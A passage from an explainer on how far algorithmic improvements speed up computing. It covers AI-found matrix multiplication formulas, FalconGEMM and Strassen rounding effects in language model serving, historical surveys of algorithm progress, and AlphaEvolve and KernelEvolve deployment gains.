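| V100, 32-bit | 8,192 | 4.2% faster | 8.5% faster |
| TPU v2, 16-bit | 8,192 | 6.6% faster | 10.3% faster |
| TPU v2, 16-bit | 20,480 | 8.4% faster | 13.9% faster |

*Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer on the research, reports that AlphaTensor's algorithm was 8.5% faster than cuBLAS on a V100. Strassen's method was already 4.2% faster, so it accounts for about half of that gain. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), put the gain at 10–20% over commonly used algorithms, which fits the larger matrices better than the size AlphaTensor optimized for.

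The formulas in the table all use 49 block multiplications instead of 64. If only the multiplications took time, they would run 31% faster than the ordinary method, so the V100 achieved a little over a quarter of the possible gain and the TPU about a third at n = 8,192. AlphaTensor's formulas beat Strassen's despite needing more additions, because the compiler merged those additions more efficiently. The formula for each chip gave a smaller speedup on the other. Ranking these formulas by operation count would have put them in the wrong order, and AlphaTensor found them only because it measured running time.

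### Forty-eight multiplications, or forty-six

AlphaEvolve's 2025 formula for 4-by-4 matrices uses 48 multiplications and, unlike AlphaTensor's formula with 47, works outside binary arithmetic. But the original version used complex numbers, a serious drawback for AI, where the matrices contain real numbers. The formula would turn these into complex sums, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. The 48 products would therefore require at least 144 real multiplications, while the schoolbook method needs only 64.

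*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) solved this problem within weeks by transforming AlphaEvolve's formula into an equivalent one that needs only fractions. Moran and colleagues later gave a general procedure that either makes such a conversion or proves it impossible. Kaporin's 48-multiplication formula, announced in 2024, has no equivalent in real numbers. AlphaEvolve's formula has no equivalent with only whole-number coefficients, so a program that uses it must also do some scaling.

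The new formula needs more additions than Strassen's. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*) calculate that their earlier version takes about 8.2 × n^2.792 operations for n × n matrices when applied all the way down to single numbers, compared with about 7 × n^2.807 for Strassen's original method. The new formula therefore needs fewer operations only when n exceeds about 38,000. Rewriting the matrices in another form lowers its constant factor to 7, but also lowers Strassen's to 5.

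The methods also differ in how much each application can magnify rounding errors. By one common measure, the factor is 144 for two levels of Strassen's method and was 288 for the first real-number version of the 48-multiplication method. Dumas and colleagues reduced the 288 to 148 in 2026, and their version was also more accurate in tests than earlier methods of this type. But it takes about 9.9 × n^2.792 operations, which raises the crossover with Strassen's method to matrices with about 11 billion rows.

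In practice, a program would use the formula once, on 16 large blocks, and multiply the blocks in the ordinary way, so it could save at most 2% compared with two levels of Strassen's method.

Forty-eight is also not the smallest number for 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives a formula that needs 46, as did a method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970. These methods develop an older idea of Winograd's:

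(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

To multiply a row (a₁, a₂) by a column (b₁, b₂), you need a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. You can get both terms with a single multiplication: (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₁a₂ + b₂b₁. The unwanted term a₁a₂ depends only on the row, so you compute it once and reuse it for every column. The other unwanted term, b₂b₁, depends only on the column, so you can reuse it for every row.

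The method relies on b₂a₂ being the same as a₂b₂, which is true for numbers but generally false for matrices. You therefore can't replace the numbers with blocks and apply the formula repeatedly to get a better exponent. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's formulas work on blocks because they never swap the order of multiplication. Reducing multiplications of single numbers brings little benefit on current chips, which multiply about as fast as they add and often do both in one step.

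### FalconGEMM

The most extensive recent tests come from FalconGEMM, which researchers at Tencent, Nvidia and several universities and institutes published in May 2026. "GEMM" is the usual abbreviation for general matrix multiplication. FalconGEMM does not search for new formulas. It takes Strassen's and many of those that AlphaTensor found, and tries to make them fast on a range of chips. The system has three parts:

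1. A code generator writes a program for a given formula, chip and number format. Writing these by hand would be impractical, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that there are millions of possible combinations.
2. An execution method reduces memory traffic. It reads each piece of A and B once and computes all the sums that need it. It also combines the block products on the chip, without sending them to memory and back. The work is divided so that few units sit idle, and ordered so that units working at the same time use nearby data.
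3. A decision rule estimates the time for each formula and for the ordinary method, then chooses the fastest. If no formula promises a gain, FalconGEMM uses the ordinary method.

Zhu and colleagues tested 960 combinations of matrix dimensions from three large AI models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.5-397B and HunyuanVideo. They compared FalconGEMM with the best standard library for each chip:

| Chip and number format | Average gain, all cases | Average gain where it chose a Strassen-type formula |
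|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, FP8 | 7.59% | 11.20% |
| Nvidia H20, 16-bit | 7.50% | 11.06% |
| Nvidia A100, 32-bit | 11.82% | 17.03% |
| AMD processor, 32-bit | 12.17% | 12.55% |
| Intel processor, 32-bit | 12.94% | 14.33% |
| ARM processor, 32-bit | 17.85% | 17.85% |

FalconGEMM was also 12–56% faster than AlphaTensor's own implementation, which was often slower than the ordinary method on smaller matrices. The phrase "surpassing hardware peaks" in the paper's title refers to a speed that Zhu and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of operations the *ordinary* method would need by the time taken. A method that skips some operations can therefore score above the peak without the chip exceeding its physical limit.

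The gains are largest for 32-bit numbers, which large language models now seldom use for matrix products. In the two formats these models commonly use, the gain averaged about 7.5%, and both tests ran on the H20, a chip with unusually slow arithmetic.

Part of the advantage may also come from better programming. With one level of Strassen's method on the H20, FalconGEMM beat cuBLAS by 3% to 17%. One level does seven-eighths of the usual multiplications, which can make a product at most 14.3% faster (8/7) if both programs are equally efficient. A gain of 17% means that cuBLAS was running less efficiently than FalconGEMM at that size.

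Zhu and colleagues then measured the prompt-processing stage of the three models, in which a model processes the whole input before generating output. The matrices are large because this stage handles many tokens at once. On average, this stage ran 18.12% faster on the A100 with 32-bit numbers, 12.24% faster on the H20 with 16-bit numbers and 11.46% faster on the H20 with FP8.

These whole-stage gains are higher than the averages for single matrix products, although Amdahl's law would lead us to expect lower ones. One reason is that FalconGEMM computed the sums of weight blocks in advance and left that work out of the timed run. It could do this because a model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. With FP8, it also merged the conversion to 8-bit numbers into its first step, which improved performance by up to 46% on short inputs. An ordinary multiplication program might gain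 from a similar change, so we can't credit the full 11.46% to Strassen's method.

The tests did not cover text generation. Where that stage is memory-bound, FalconGEMM's own rule would choose the ordinary method.

### When rounding lets later text change earlier answers

A fast method must also give acceptable answers. Zhu and colleagues report that FalconGEMM's errors were about 17% smaller than those of AlphaTensor's implementation, but both are Strassen-type methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a problem that such comparisons don't detect.

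When a language model processes text, the matrix A has one row for each token. The model's output at a given token should depend only on that token and those before it in the same text, a property Xie and colleagues call prefix invariance. Ordinary matrix multiplication preserves this property because each row of the product C depends on only one row of A. Strassen's method adds the top half of A to the bottom half, so if A has 8,192 rows, it adds row 4,097 to row 1. Later steps subtract row 4,097, but rounding the sum can leave a trace of it. A token can then influence the model's output at an earlier position.

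Xie and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open language model, on 240 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, a science test. They took the model's answer to be the option whose words it gave the highest probability. For each word, they kept the text before it, replaced everything after it, and still scored the original word. The replacement should have made no difference.

| Method | Correct answers, original text | Answers changed by later text |
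|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model, ordinary method | 34.58% | 0% |
| FP8, ordinary method | 33.75% | 0% |
| FalconGEMM, two versions | 31.67% and 32.92% | 7.50% and 4.17% |
| Xie and colleagues' corrected FP8 versions, one and two levels | 35.42% and 32.92% | 5.83% and 10.00% |

A developer who checked only the number of correct answers would have seen little wrong with most of these methods. Of the 14 answers that the corrected one-level version changed, nine were wrong both times, three went from right to wrong, and two went from wrong to right, so the number of correct answers fell by only one.

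With these methods, one user's request can also affect another user's answer, because services often process several requests together, which makes their tokens rows of the same matrix. In a test with 164 open-ended questions, changing only the text of a different request changed 40–52% of the same model's answers. Most changes were minor, but 4–8% of answers went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The privacy risk may be more serious. In at least 99.4% of cases, the researchers could use one request's most likely next words and their probabilities to identify which of 32 candidate texts the other request contained.

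More precise numbers reduce the effect but don't eliminate it. SubCuber, a library of Strassen-type programs, uses 16-bit numbers. In a test with random matrices, replacing the bottom half of the rows changed 42% of the entries in the top half of the result, though by at most about 1% of their average size.

Choosing a better formula doesn't solve the problem either. Xie and colleagues proved that a formula in which no product mixes later rows into earlier results needs as many multiplications as the ordinary method. They also tried 512 versions of two-level Strassen that differ only in where the plus and minus signs are. All have the same operation count and the same scores on the usual measures of rounding error, so an automated search using those measures would have given them all the same score. With FP8, however, the worst version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts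 text, was 772 times the best version's.

### From 23.4% to a few percent

Xie and colleagues propose converting each row to integers before adding any rows together. Integer sums involve no rounding as long as they stay in range, so the unwanted rows cancel exactly. The result matches ordinary 8-bit integer multiplication of the same numbers bit for bit.

The sums must still fit into 8 bits, which can hold values up to 127. One level of Strassen's method adds at most two entries at a time, so each entry can be at most 63. Two levels add as many as four entries at a time, which lowers the limit to 31. Rounding the original numbers to so few integers loses too much information, and predictions on three of four models were worse than with ordinary FP8. Xie and colleagues therefore used only one level in their service and gave up nearly half of the 23.4% saving.

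Turning the remaining saving into speed took a lot of engineering. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the first one-level programs took two to three times as long as the ordinary method, and the first two-level program took 28 times as long. After optimization, the one-level version took about 7% less time than the ordinary method, and the two-level version about 11% less. On the larger matrices of a language model, the one-level program took 8–11% less time.

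The researchers then ran their method in SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, on H20 chips. They compared it with SGLang's own FP8 method, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The saving shrank as follows:

| What is measured | Saving |
|---|---|
| Block multiplications, two levels | 23.4% |
| Block multiplications, one level | 12.5% |
| Time for the matrix product | 8.4–10.8% |
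| Time to process 8,192 prompt tokens (8-billion-parameter models) | 4.1–5.5% |
| Time per unit of work in the whole service | 1.2–5.3% |

The last row corresponds to the 1.2–5.6% higher throughput that Xie and colleagues report. Much of the drop in speedup from the matrix product to the whole batch comes from work that the method does not speed up, such as attention. Preparing the integers and their sums also takes longer than SGLang takes to prepare its FP8 numbers, by 2.3–2.5% of the batch time.

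The gain depends on how customers use the service. It was 2.0–5.5% for long prompts with a one-token answer, but only 1.2–1.7% for AI agents that worked in several turns. The agents reused most of their earlier input and generated more text, so large matrix products made up less of the work.

The comparison with FP8 also mixes two changes, because the new method both uses integers and does fewer multiplications. To separate them, Xie and colleagues ran the two 8-billion-parameter models with the same integers and ordinary multiplication. Strassen's method had 4.3–6.7% higher throughput than this baseline on the workloads dominated by long prompts. On chat and agent workloads the gain was 1.4–2.9%, which is within the variation of up to 3.5% between repeated runs.

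The new method did not reduce quality. Its predictions were closer to the 16-bit model's than SGLang's FP8 predictions were, partly because the researchers also used better techniques for converting the weights to integers.

At these rates, a company that spends $10 million a year on H20 chips to serve such models could do the same work for about $120,000 to $530,000 less, before engineering costs.

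The speedup does not carry over to every chip. When Xie and colleagues ran an earlier version of their one-level programs on an H100, it returned the same results but took 1.32 times as long as ordinary integer multiplication, compared with 0.925 times as long on the H20. They had not tuned the programs for the H100, and a tuned version would probably be faster. But the H100 also handles smaller matrices less efficiently: eight half-size products took 1.10–1.13 times as long as the full-size product they would replace. At that rate, seven would take 96–99% as long, so the method would save time only if all the additions fit within the remaining 1–4%.

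## How often have past algorithm improvements mattered?

Matrix multiplication may be an unusual case. Practical programs use nothing from the half century of work on its exponent since Strassen, but better algorithms have helped much more with some other problems. In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors in many areas. An undated conference draft, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, describes the example behind this claim. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

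A single problem can't show how typical such progress is, so *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveys the problems that computer science students learn about.

### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson looked at the courses of 20 leading computer science programs and picked 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases and bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one influential textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no early textbooks, so the total was 57. A problem qualified if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it directly. The second condition removed teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Using 1,137 research papers, they collected the algorithms for 113 problems, about eight per problem. They call the algorithms for one problem a family.

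An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the number of steps for the worst possible input. One of the problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Later ones took n², then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found one that takes about n. Another method from 1982 didn't count because it also takes about n steps. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, for a total of 163 across all families.

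To compare families with hardware, Sherry and Thompson converted each family's total gain into an average yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (steps of the first algorithm / steps of the best algorithm)^(1/years) − 1

The rate depends heavily on the size of the problem. Suppose a single discovery in 50 years reduces n² steps to n. For n = 1,000 this is a thousandfold gain, or 15% a year. For n = 1 million it is 32% a year, and for n = 1 billion it is 51%. Processor speed improved by roughly 32% a year between 1978 and 2017 on the benchmark that the survey used, so the same discovery can fall behind hardware or beat it. The survey's results show the same effect:

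| Problem size n | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family beats hardware only when n exceeds about a trillion.

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these large gains came from replacing an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with one whose running time grows as a fixed power of n. For example, an optimal binary search tree arranges sorted data to minimize the average time to look something up. Trying every tree takes exponential time, but a method that Donald Knuth published in 1971 takes only about n² steps. Faster hardware can't produce similar gains, because if a method takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a thousand times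 faster can handle only ten more items.

The conference draft, which seems to be older than the published article, had looser rules and included 128 families. Of these, 13% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, and 17%, 30% and 45% had improved faster than hardware at the three problem sizes. The results therefore depend little on exactly which textbook problems were included.

### Growth rates and practical value

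The main analysis ignores constant factors. To check whether this matters, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including constants barely changed the gains, so galactic algorithms seem to be rare in these families. Constants may reduce the gains more in the other 35%, because complicated algorithms are harder to analyze and may also have larger constants.

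Matrix multiplication shows how far off the measure can be. For matrices with 1,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.37 would count as a nearly 80-fold improvement. In practice, nobody uses the methods with an exponent of 2.37, and Strassen's method saves around 10% on much larger matrices.

Judging algorithms by their worst possible input can also mislead. Linear programs are problems such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most from limited materials. The simplex method, the traditional way to solve them, takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs but is usually fast on real ones. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that another approach, the ellipsoid method, never takes exponential time. This was a huge advance by a worst-case standard, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that no implementation has ever performed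 well in practice. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar introduced a method with a similar guarantee that was also fast in practice, and modern software uses its descendants alongside simplex.

The survey misses some valuable improvements because it leaves out algorithms that give approximate answers, use less memory or divide the same work among more processors. According to the conference draft, Netflix announced in 2018 that it could deliver the same video quality with a third of the bandwidth it had needed two years earlier. The survey excludes such gains because video compression has no exact right answer.

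The survey also has no data on adoption, so it counts an algorithm that runs on every phone the same as one that nobody has ever programmed, if both lower the growth rate equally.

### What later surveys add

Researchers at MIT have compared the best known algorithms with what mathematicians have proved possible, beginning with Liu (2021), *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*. According to Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, this work found that around half of the problems already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, cite a figure of 64%. Where the growth rate is already the best possible, an AI system can still find lower constant factors or exploit easy inputs, but it can't improve the worst-case growth rate.

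Rome and colleagues also studied the working memory that algorithms need, using a slightly larger set of 118 problems. For nearly 80% of the families, the growth rate of memory use had not improved since the first algorithm. Many of the first algorithms already used little memory, but researchers also seem to have paid less attention to memory, since only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm analyzed its memory use. For 17% of the problems, programmers must choose between an algorithm with fewer steps and one that needs less memory. Where memory traffic limits speed, the algorithm with fewer steps may be slower.

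Parallel algorithms have become a larger source of progress. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had improvements in their parallel algorithms than in their sequential ones. Li and colleagues put the typical speedup at 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and up to about a million times on a supercomputer. But dividing work among processors doesn't reduce the total amount of work, so a parallel algorithm can save a lot of time without saving much money.

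Accepting a small error can bring larger gains, though only for some problems. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis tailored to that case. An approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues found that about a fifth of the 118 problems had gained significantly from approximation. At the particular problem sizes they calculated, 85–90% of the problems had no noticeable speedup, several had an enormous one, and very few fell in between.

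### Evidence from running times

For some problems, researchers have kept old software and can measure how much faster the new versions are. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020 for each test problem, on the same computer. It covers linear programs and also mixed-integer programs, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Airlines, factories and power companies use these solvers for planning. The new solvers were about nine times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Computers became about 20 times faster over the same period.

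Koch and colleagues attribute the ninefold gain mainly to better use of the zeros in the data, carefully optimized subroutines, better simplification of the problem before solving it, and parallel processing. Theory contributed little. The mixed-integer solvers gained from many new rules for finding good solutions early and ruling out bad ones. We can't assign each rule a share of the 50-fold gain, because one rule often makes another more effective.

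These averages hide large differences between problems. On nine examples for which the researchers also compared old and new computers, the combined gain from hardware and software ranged from 33 to 43,725 times. The averages also leave out much of the progress on the hardest problems. For 149 of the test problems, no old solver could finish within 24 hours, so the speedup could not be measured. On the other hand, developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems, which makes these solvers look better than they would on unfamiliar ones.

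Older estimates for mixed-integer programs are much higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that speed on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a total speedup of 780,000 times from 1991 to 2015. But according to Koch and colleagues, when Andrea Lodi directly compared a 1991 version of the solver CPLEX with one from 2007, the average speedup was only 68 times. Doubling every 13 months would have given about 28,000 times over those 16 years. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from problems that the old version couldn't finish within the time limit. It solved only 15% of Lodi's problems, compared with 67% for the new version, and the comparison didn't measure how long it would have taken to solve the rest.

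Software for satisfiability (SAT), the general form of 3-SAT, has also improved a great deal. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old and three new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. They gave each solver 15 minutes per problem and counted how many of 200 problems it solved:

| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
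| Computer from 1999 | 37–73 | 77–106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 71–93 | 188–195 |

Twenty years of better software thus helped slightly more than twenty years of better hardware. The oldest solver solved only 76 problems on the new computer, up from 73 on the old one. Developers have often tuned their software on these problems, which may favor the newer solvers. Even so, the improvement is large. Sherry and Thompson's measure would not count it, because these solvers' worst-case running time is still exponential.

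### Grace's six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected similar evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper aimed to estimate how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on better algorithms. The six domains were SAT solvers, games, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning.

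In many of these domains, algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware did. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, roughly half of it from faster computers. Factoring records grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but people also spent far more computing time on them, so the contribution of algorithms was unclear. Progress was usually incremental and fairly smooth over periods of several years.

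Grace warns that people tend to write about the algorithms that improved fastest, and the SAT data show how much this can matter. In one example that a researcher picked to illustrate the field's progress, the solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace looked at 189 problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the fastest solver took 35% less time after two years, equivalent to a speedup of about 24% a year.

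Programs can also become faster when programmers apply known methods they had not yet used. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an online essay, describes a translation program that checked every pair of French and English words against every sentence in a collection. With 30,000 words in each language and 100,000 sentences, it made about 90 trillion checks. Counting only the pairs that occur in each sentence reduces this to about 10 million. In the writer's experience, slowing the growth of running time with input size either doesn't help or makes a program at least 1,000 times faster, while rewriting slow code in a faster language often makes it 10 to 100 times faster. These are one programmer's anecdotes, but they suggest that much ordinary software is far less efficient than existing knowledge allows.

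### Base rates for a forecaster

The survey's figure of 14% is the share of problem families that had transformative gains over several decades, not the chance that a new algorithm will be transformative. About 16 families had such gains, and the survey contains 163 improvements. If each family's gain came from a single discovery, about one improvement in ten was transformative. This rough estimate applies only to new algorithms that lower the best known growth rate for a textbook problem. Many algorithms found by AI don't do that, including AlphaEvolve's formula for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices, which didn't improve the best known exponent for matrix multiplication.

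A forecaster who wants to know how fast working software improves can use the measured running times instead:

| Software | Period | Total speedup on fixed hardware | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 times | 12% |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 times | 23% |
| Mixed-integer programs (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 68 times | 30% |
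| Mixed-integer programs (*The Discrete Dantzig Selector*) | 1991–2015 | 780,000 times | 76% |
| SAT competition problems (Grace) | 2007–2011 | 1.5 times every two years | 24% |

For a problem that many skilled people work on, 10–30% a year seems a reasonable starting estimate of the rate of algorithmic improvement. Rates can be much higher while the software is young or when new hardware makes a different approach practical. In 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a GPU-based linear-program solver that was about three to seven times faster than its predecessor on a standard set of problems. For a randomly chosen problem, the rate is probably below 10%, because the available records mostly cover software that people are trying to improve.

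All these rates come from a time when people did the searching. A researcher who must spend months on an idea will usually pick one that looks useful. An AI system can try thousands of ideas, including many that no person would have tried. Suppose people pursue 100 ideas and 10 save money, while an AI system produces 10,000 algorithms and 50 save money. The share of useful ones falls from 10% to 0.5%, but the number rises fivefold. A forecaster who applied the human rate to the AI system's output would expect 1,000 useful algorithms, 20 times too many.

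The share could also rise. Solvers improved mostly through many small changes that developers could test by timing the solver, and an automated search with a good evaluator can do the same kind of work. AI could also put more existing theory to use. The biggest single jump in the history of commercial mixed-integer solvers, almost tenfold between two versions, came when developers added techniques that theorists had already worked out, some in the 1950s. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reproduces a chart that labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

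Neither possibility removes the limits on how far algorithms for a given problem can improve. Some problems already have algorithms whose running time grows at the optimal rate, and software now solves many others so quickly that little is left to gain. In Grace's competition data, SAT problems that had taken more than 100 seconds needed 24% less time each year, but those that had taken less than a second needed only 9% less. Koch and colleagues found that once a mixed-integer problem becomes easy, most further speedups come from hardware.

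We also can't infer from the historical rates how much faster progress would have been with more effort. Grace could measure how much the algorithms improved, but had little information on how many hours people had spent improving them. A forecaster therefore can't tell from these data alone whether a thousandfold increase in search by AI would double a rate of 20% a year, raise it much further or barely change it.

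## Which AI-found algorithms are in use, and what have they saved?

AI systems have been supplying code for widely used software since at least 2023, so forecasters no longer have to rely only on the history of human research. Google and Meta have published the most figures. Google reports gains of about 1% in data-center scheduling and in training Gemini, while Meta reports that two of its advertising models process 25–60% more work on the same chips. Where the companies describe what changed, the gains came from better scheduling, tuning or a closer fit with the hardware, rather than from algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with input size.

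### AlphaDev's sorting routines

In 2023, DeepMind presented AlphaDev, an AI system that searched for faster ways to sort very short lists. Programs often sort a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces, and they call a special routine to sort pieces with only a few items. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev learned by playing a game, in which each move added one machine instruction to a routine. It earned points for routines that were correct and fast.

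AlphaDev's routine sorts three items in 17 instructions instead of 18. Suppose the items are A, B and C, and the routine has already ordered B and C so that B ≤ C. The usual routine then finds the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's finds only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer because C can't be smaller than B.

The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added AlphaDev's sorting routines to their standard C++ library. DeepMind compared them with the library's previous routines and measured speedups of up to 70% for lists of five items, but only 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. By Amdahl's law, the short routines must have taken only about 4% of the time needed to sort a long list. Part of the gain on short lists came from the already known technique of avoiding branches, which are points where the processor has to guess the next instruction.

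### AlphaEvolve's first deployments at Google

Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve's first production results in May 2025. Google made all the measurements on its own systems.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Google's data centers worldwide |
| Matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster | One operation in Gemini |
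| The same kernel | 1% less time | Gemini's training as a whole |
| FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | One operation |
| Arithmetic circuit | No figure | Part of a Google AI chip (TPU) |

The scheduling rule works within Borg, the system that decides which machine runs each job. If a machine has 32 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and each job needs 4 cores and 32 gigabytes, four jobs fill the memory and leave 16 cores idle. A better rule would send the machine some jobs that need many cores and little memory. AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and Google then confirmed the gain in its data centers. The rule is a short formula that engineers can read and debug, and it had been running for more than a year by the time of the announcement.

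This gain is for the whole fleet, so we don't need to scale it down by the share of time that one operation takes. Recovering 0.7% is worth about $70 million a year for every $10 billion a company spends annually on computing.

The FlashAttention figure needs more caution. AlphaEvolve sped up this attention kernel by editing low-level instructions that a compiler had already optimized. The reported speedup of "up to" 32.5% is a best case, and Novikov and colleagues write of "future savings" from this kind of work, not savings already made. If attention took up 20% of a job's time, a 32.5% speedup would shorten the job by about 5%.

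AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the chip circuit, and the new version had to pass tests showing that it gave the same results. Google included the change in the design of an upcoming TPU. But according to the technical paper, software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve improved a circuit that experts had already optimized, but the finished chip would probably have been the same without its change.

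### Working backwards from Gemini's 1%

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's kernel by finding a better way to divide a large matrix product into pieces that suit Google's chips. It didn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations. The 23% speedup is an average over matrices of different sizes, measured against a rule that Google's experts had designed.

By Amdahl's law, the kernel took up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time before the change. If its share was p, making it 23% faster saved p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187p of the total time, so a total saving of 1% gives p = 5.3%. If Google instead meant that the kernel took 23% less time, p would be 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded, and a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put p between about 3% and 8%.

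The kernel originally took up about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%. A second 23% speedup would save 0.8%, because the kernel now takes up less of the total. To shorten training by 10%, AlphaEvolve would need 23% speedups in operations that together take up more than half of training time.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Tuning such a kernel had taken experts weeks, and the automated search took days.

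### The May 2026 report

A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs and reported several new uses within Google.

AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Spanner, a large database system, by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of data written to data stored. Spanner first writes new data to small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones. Each merge writes the same data again, so storing one gigabyte might require writing ten. AlphaEvolve improved the rules that decide which files to merge and when, which in this example would cut the ten gigabytes to eight. Writing less reduces wear on the storage devices and leaves more of their capacity for other work. It doesn't make the database 20% faster, since Spanner also has to read data and process requests.

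AlphaEvolve also provided ideas for new compiler strategies that reduced the storage programs take up by nearly 9%. It found better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to remove from fast memory when it is full. The search took two days, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much faster the new policies make the machines.

Google has also begun to offer AlphaEvolve to other companies:

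| Customer | What changed | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training of one of its largest models | Twice as fast, with better quality |
| Schrödinger (drug discovery software) | Training and use of models that predict the forces between atoms | About 4 times as fast |
| Substrate (chip manufacturing) | Simulation of how chips are printed | "Multi-fold" speedup |
| FM Logistic (logistics) | Route planning | 10.4% more efficient routes |
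| WPP (advertising) | Models of campaign data | 10% more accurate than manually tuned models |

By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of a whole job requires changes to parts that take up at least half of its running time, so Klarna's result can't have come from one small kernel. A fourfold speedup, such as Schrödinger's, requires changes to at least three quarters. Both gains are far larger than the 1% in Gemini's training, most likely because Google's engineers had already spent years optimizing Gemini, while the customers' programs probably had more inefficiencies left. Google also chose which customers to include in its post, which it introduced as a collection of AlphaEvolve's most significant results.

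A large percentage saving can be worth little if the job is small. FM Logistic saves more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If this is the 10.4% saving, the routes covered about 144,000 kilometers before the change. At an assumed cost of $2 per kilometer, that is about $30,000 a year, which would repay a $50,000 project in 20 months.

Some other results in the report improve quality, and how much they save depends on how people use them. For example, AlphaEvolve improved a model that proposes settings for an electricity grid. The share of problems for which the model found a workable solution rose from 14% to more than 88%. If a slower method has to repair every failed answer, the improved model needs about a seventh as many repairs. But the baseline was an earlier version of Google's own model, not the software that grid operators use.

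### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta has also published gains for whole models in regular use. It selects advertisements with more than a thousand models, which run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own MTIA chips. Each combination of model and chip may need its own kernels. Meta's KernelEvolve system writes these kernels, tests whether they give the right answers, and uses detailed timing data to choose what to try next.

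Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, gives two production figures:

- Andromeda, an advertising model, handled over 60% more requests on the same Nvidia GPUs. The baseline already used Nvidia's libraries and torch.compile, a standard tool that optimizes models automatically.
- Another advertising model trained with over 25% higher throughput on MTIA chips. Meta doesn't describe the baseline.

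A 60% increase in throughput means each request takes 37.5% less GPU time. A 25% increase cuts the time per unit of training by 20%. Both figures are for whole models, so they already account for Amdahl's law.

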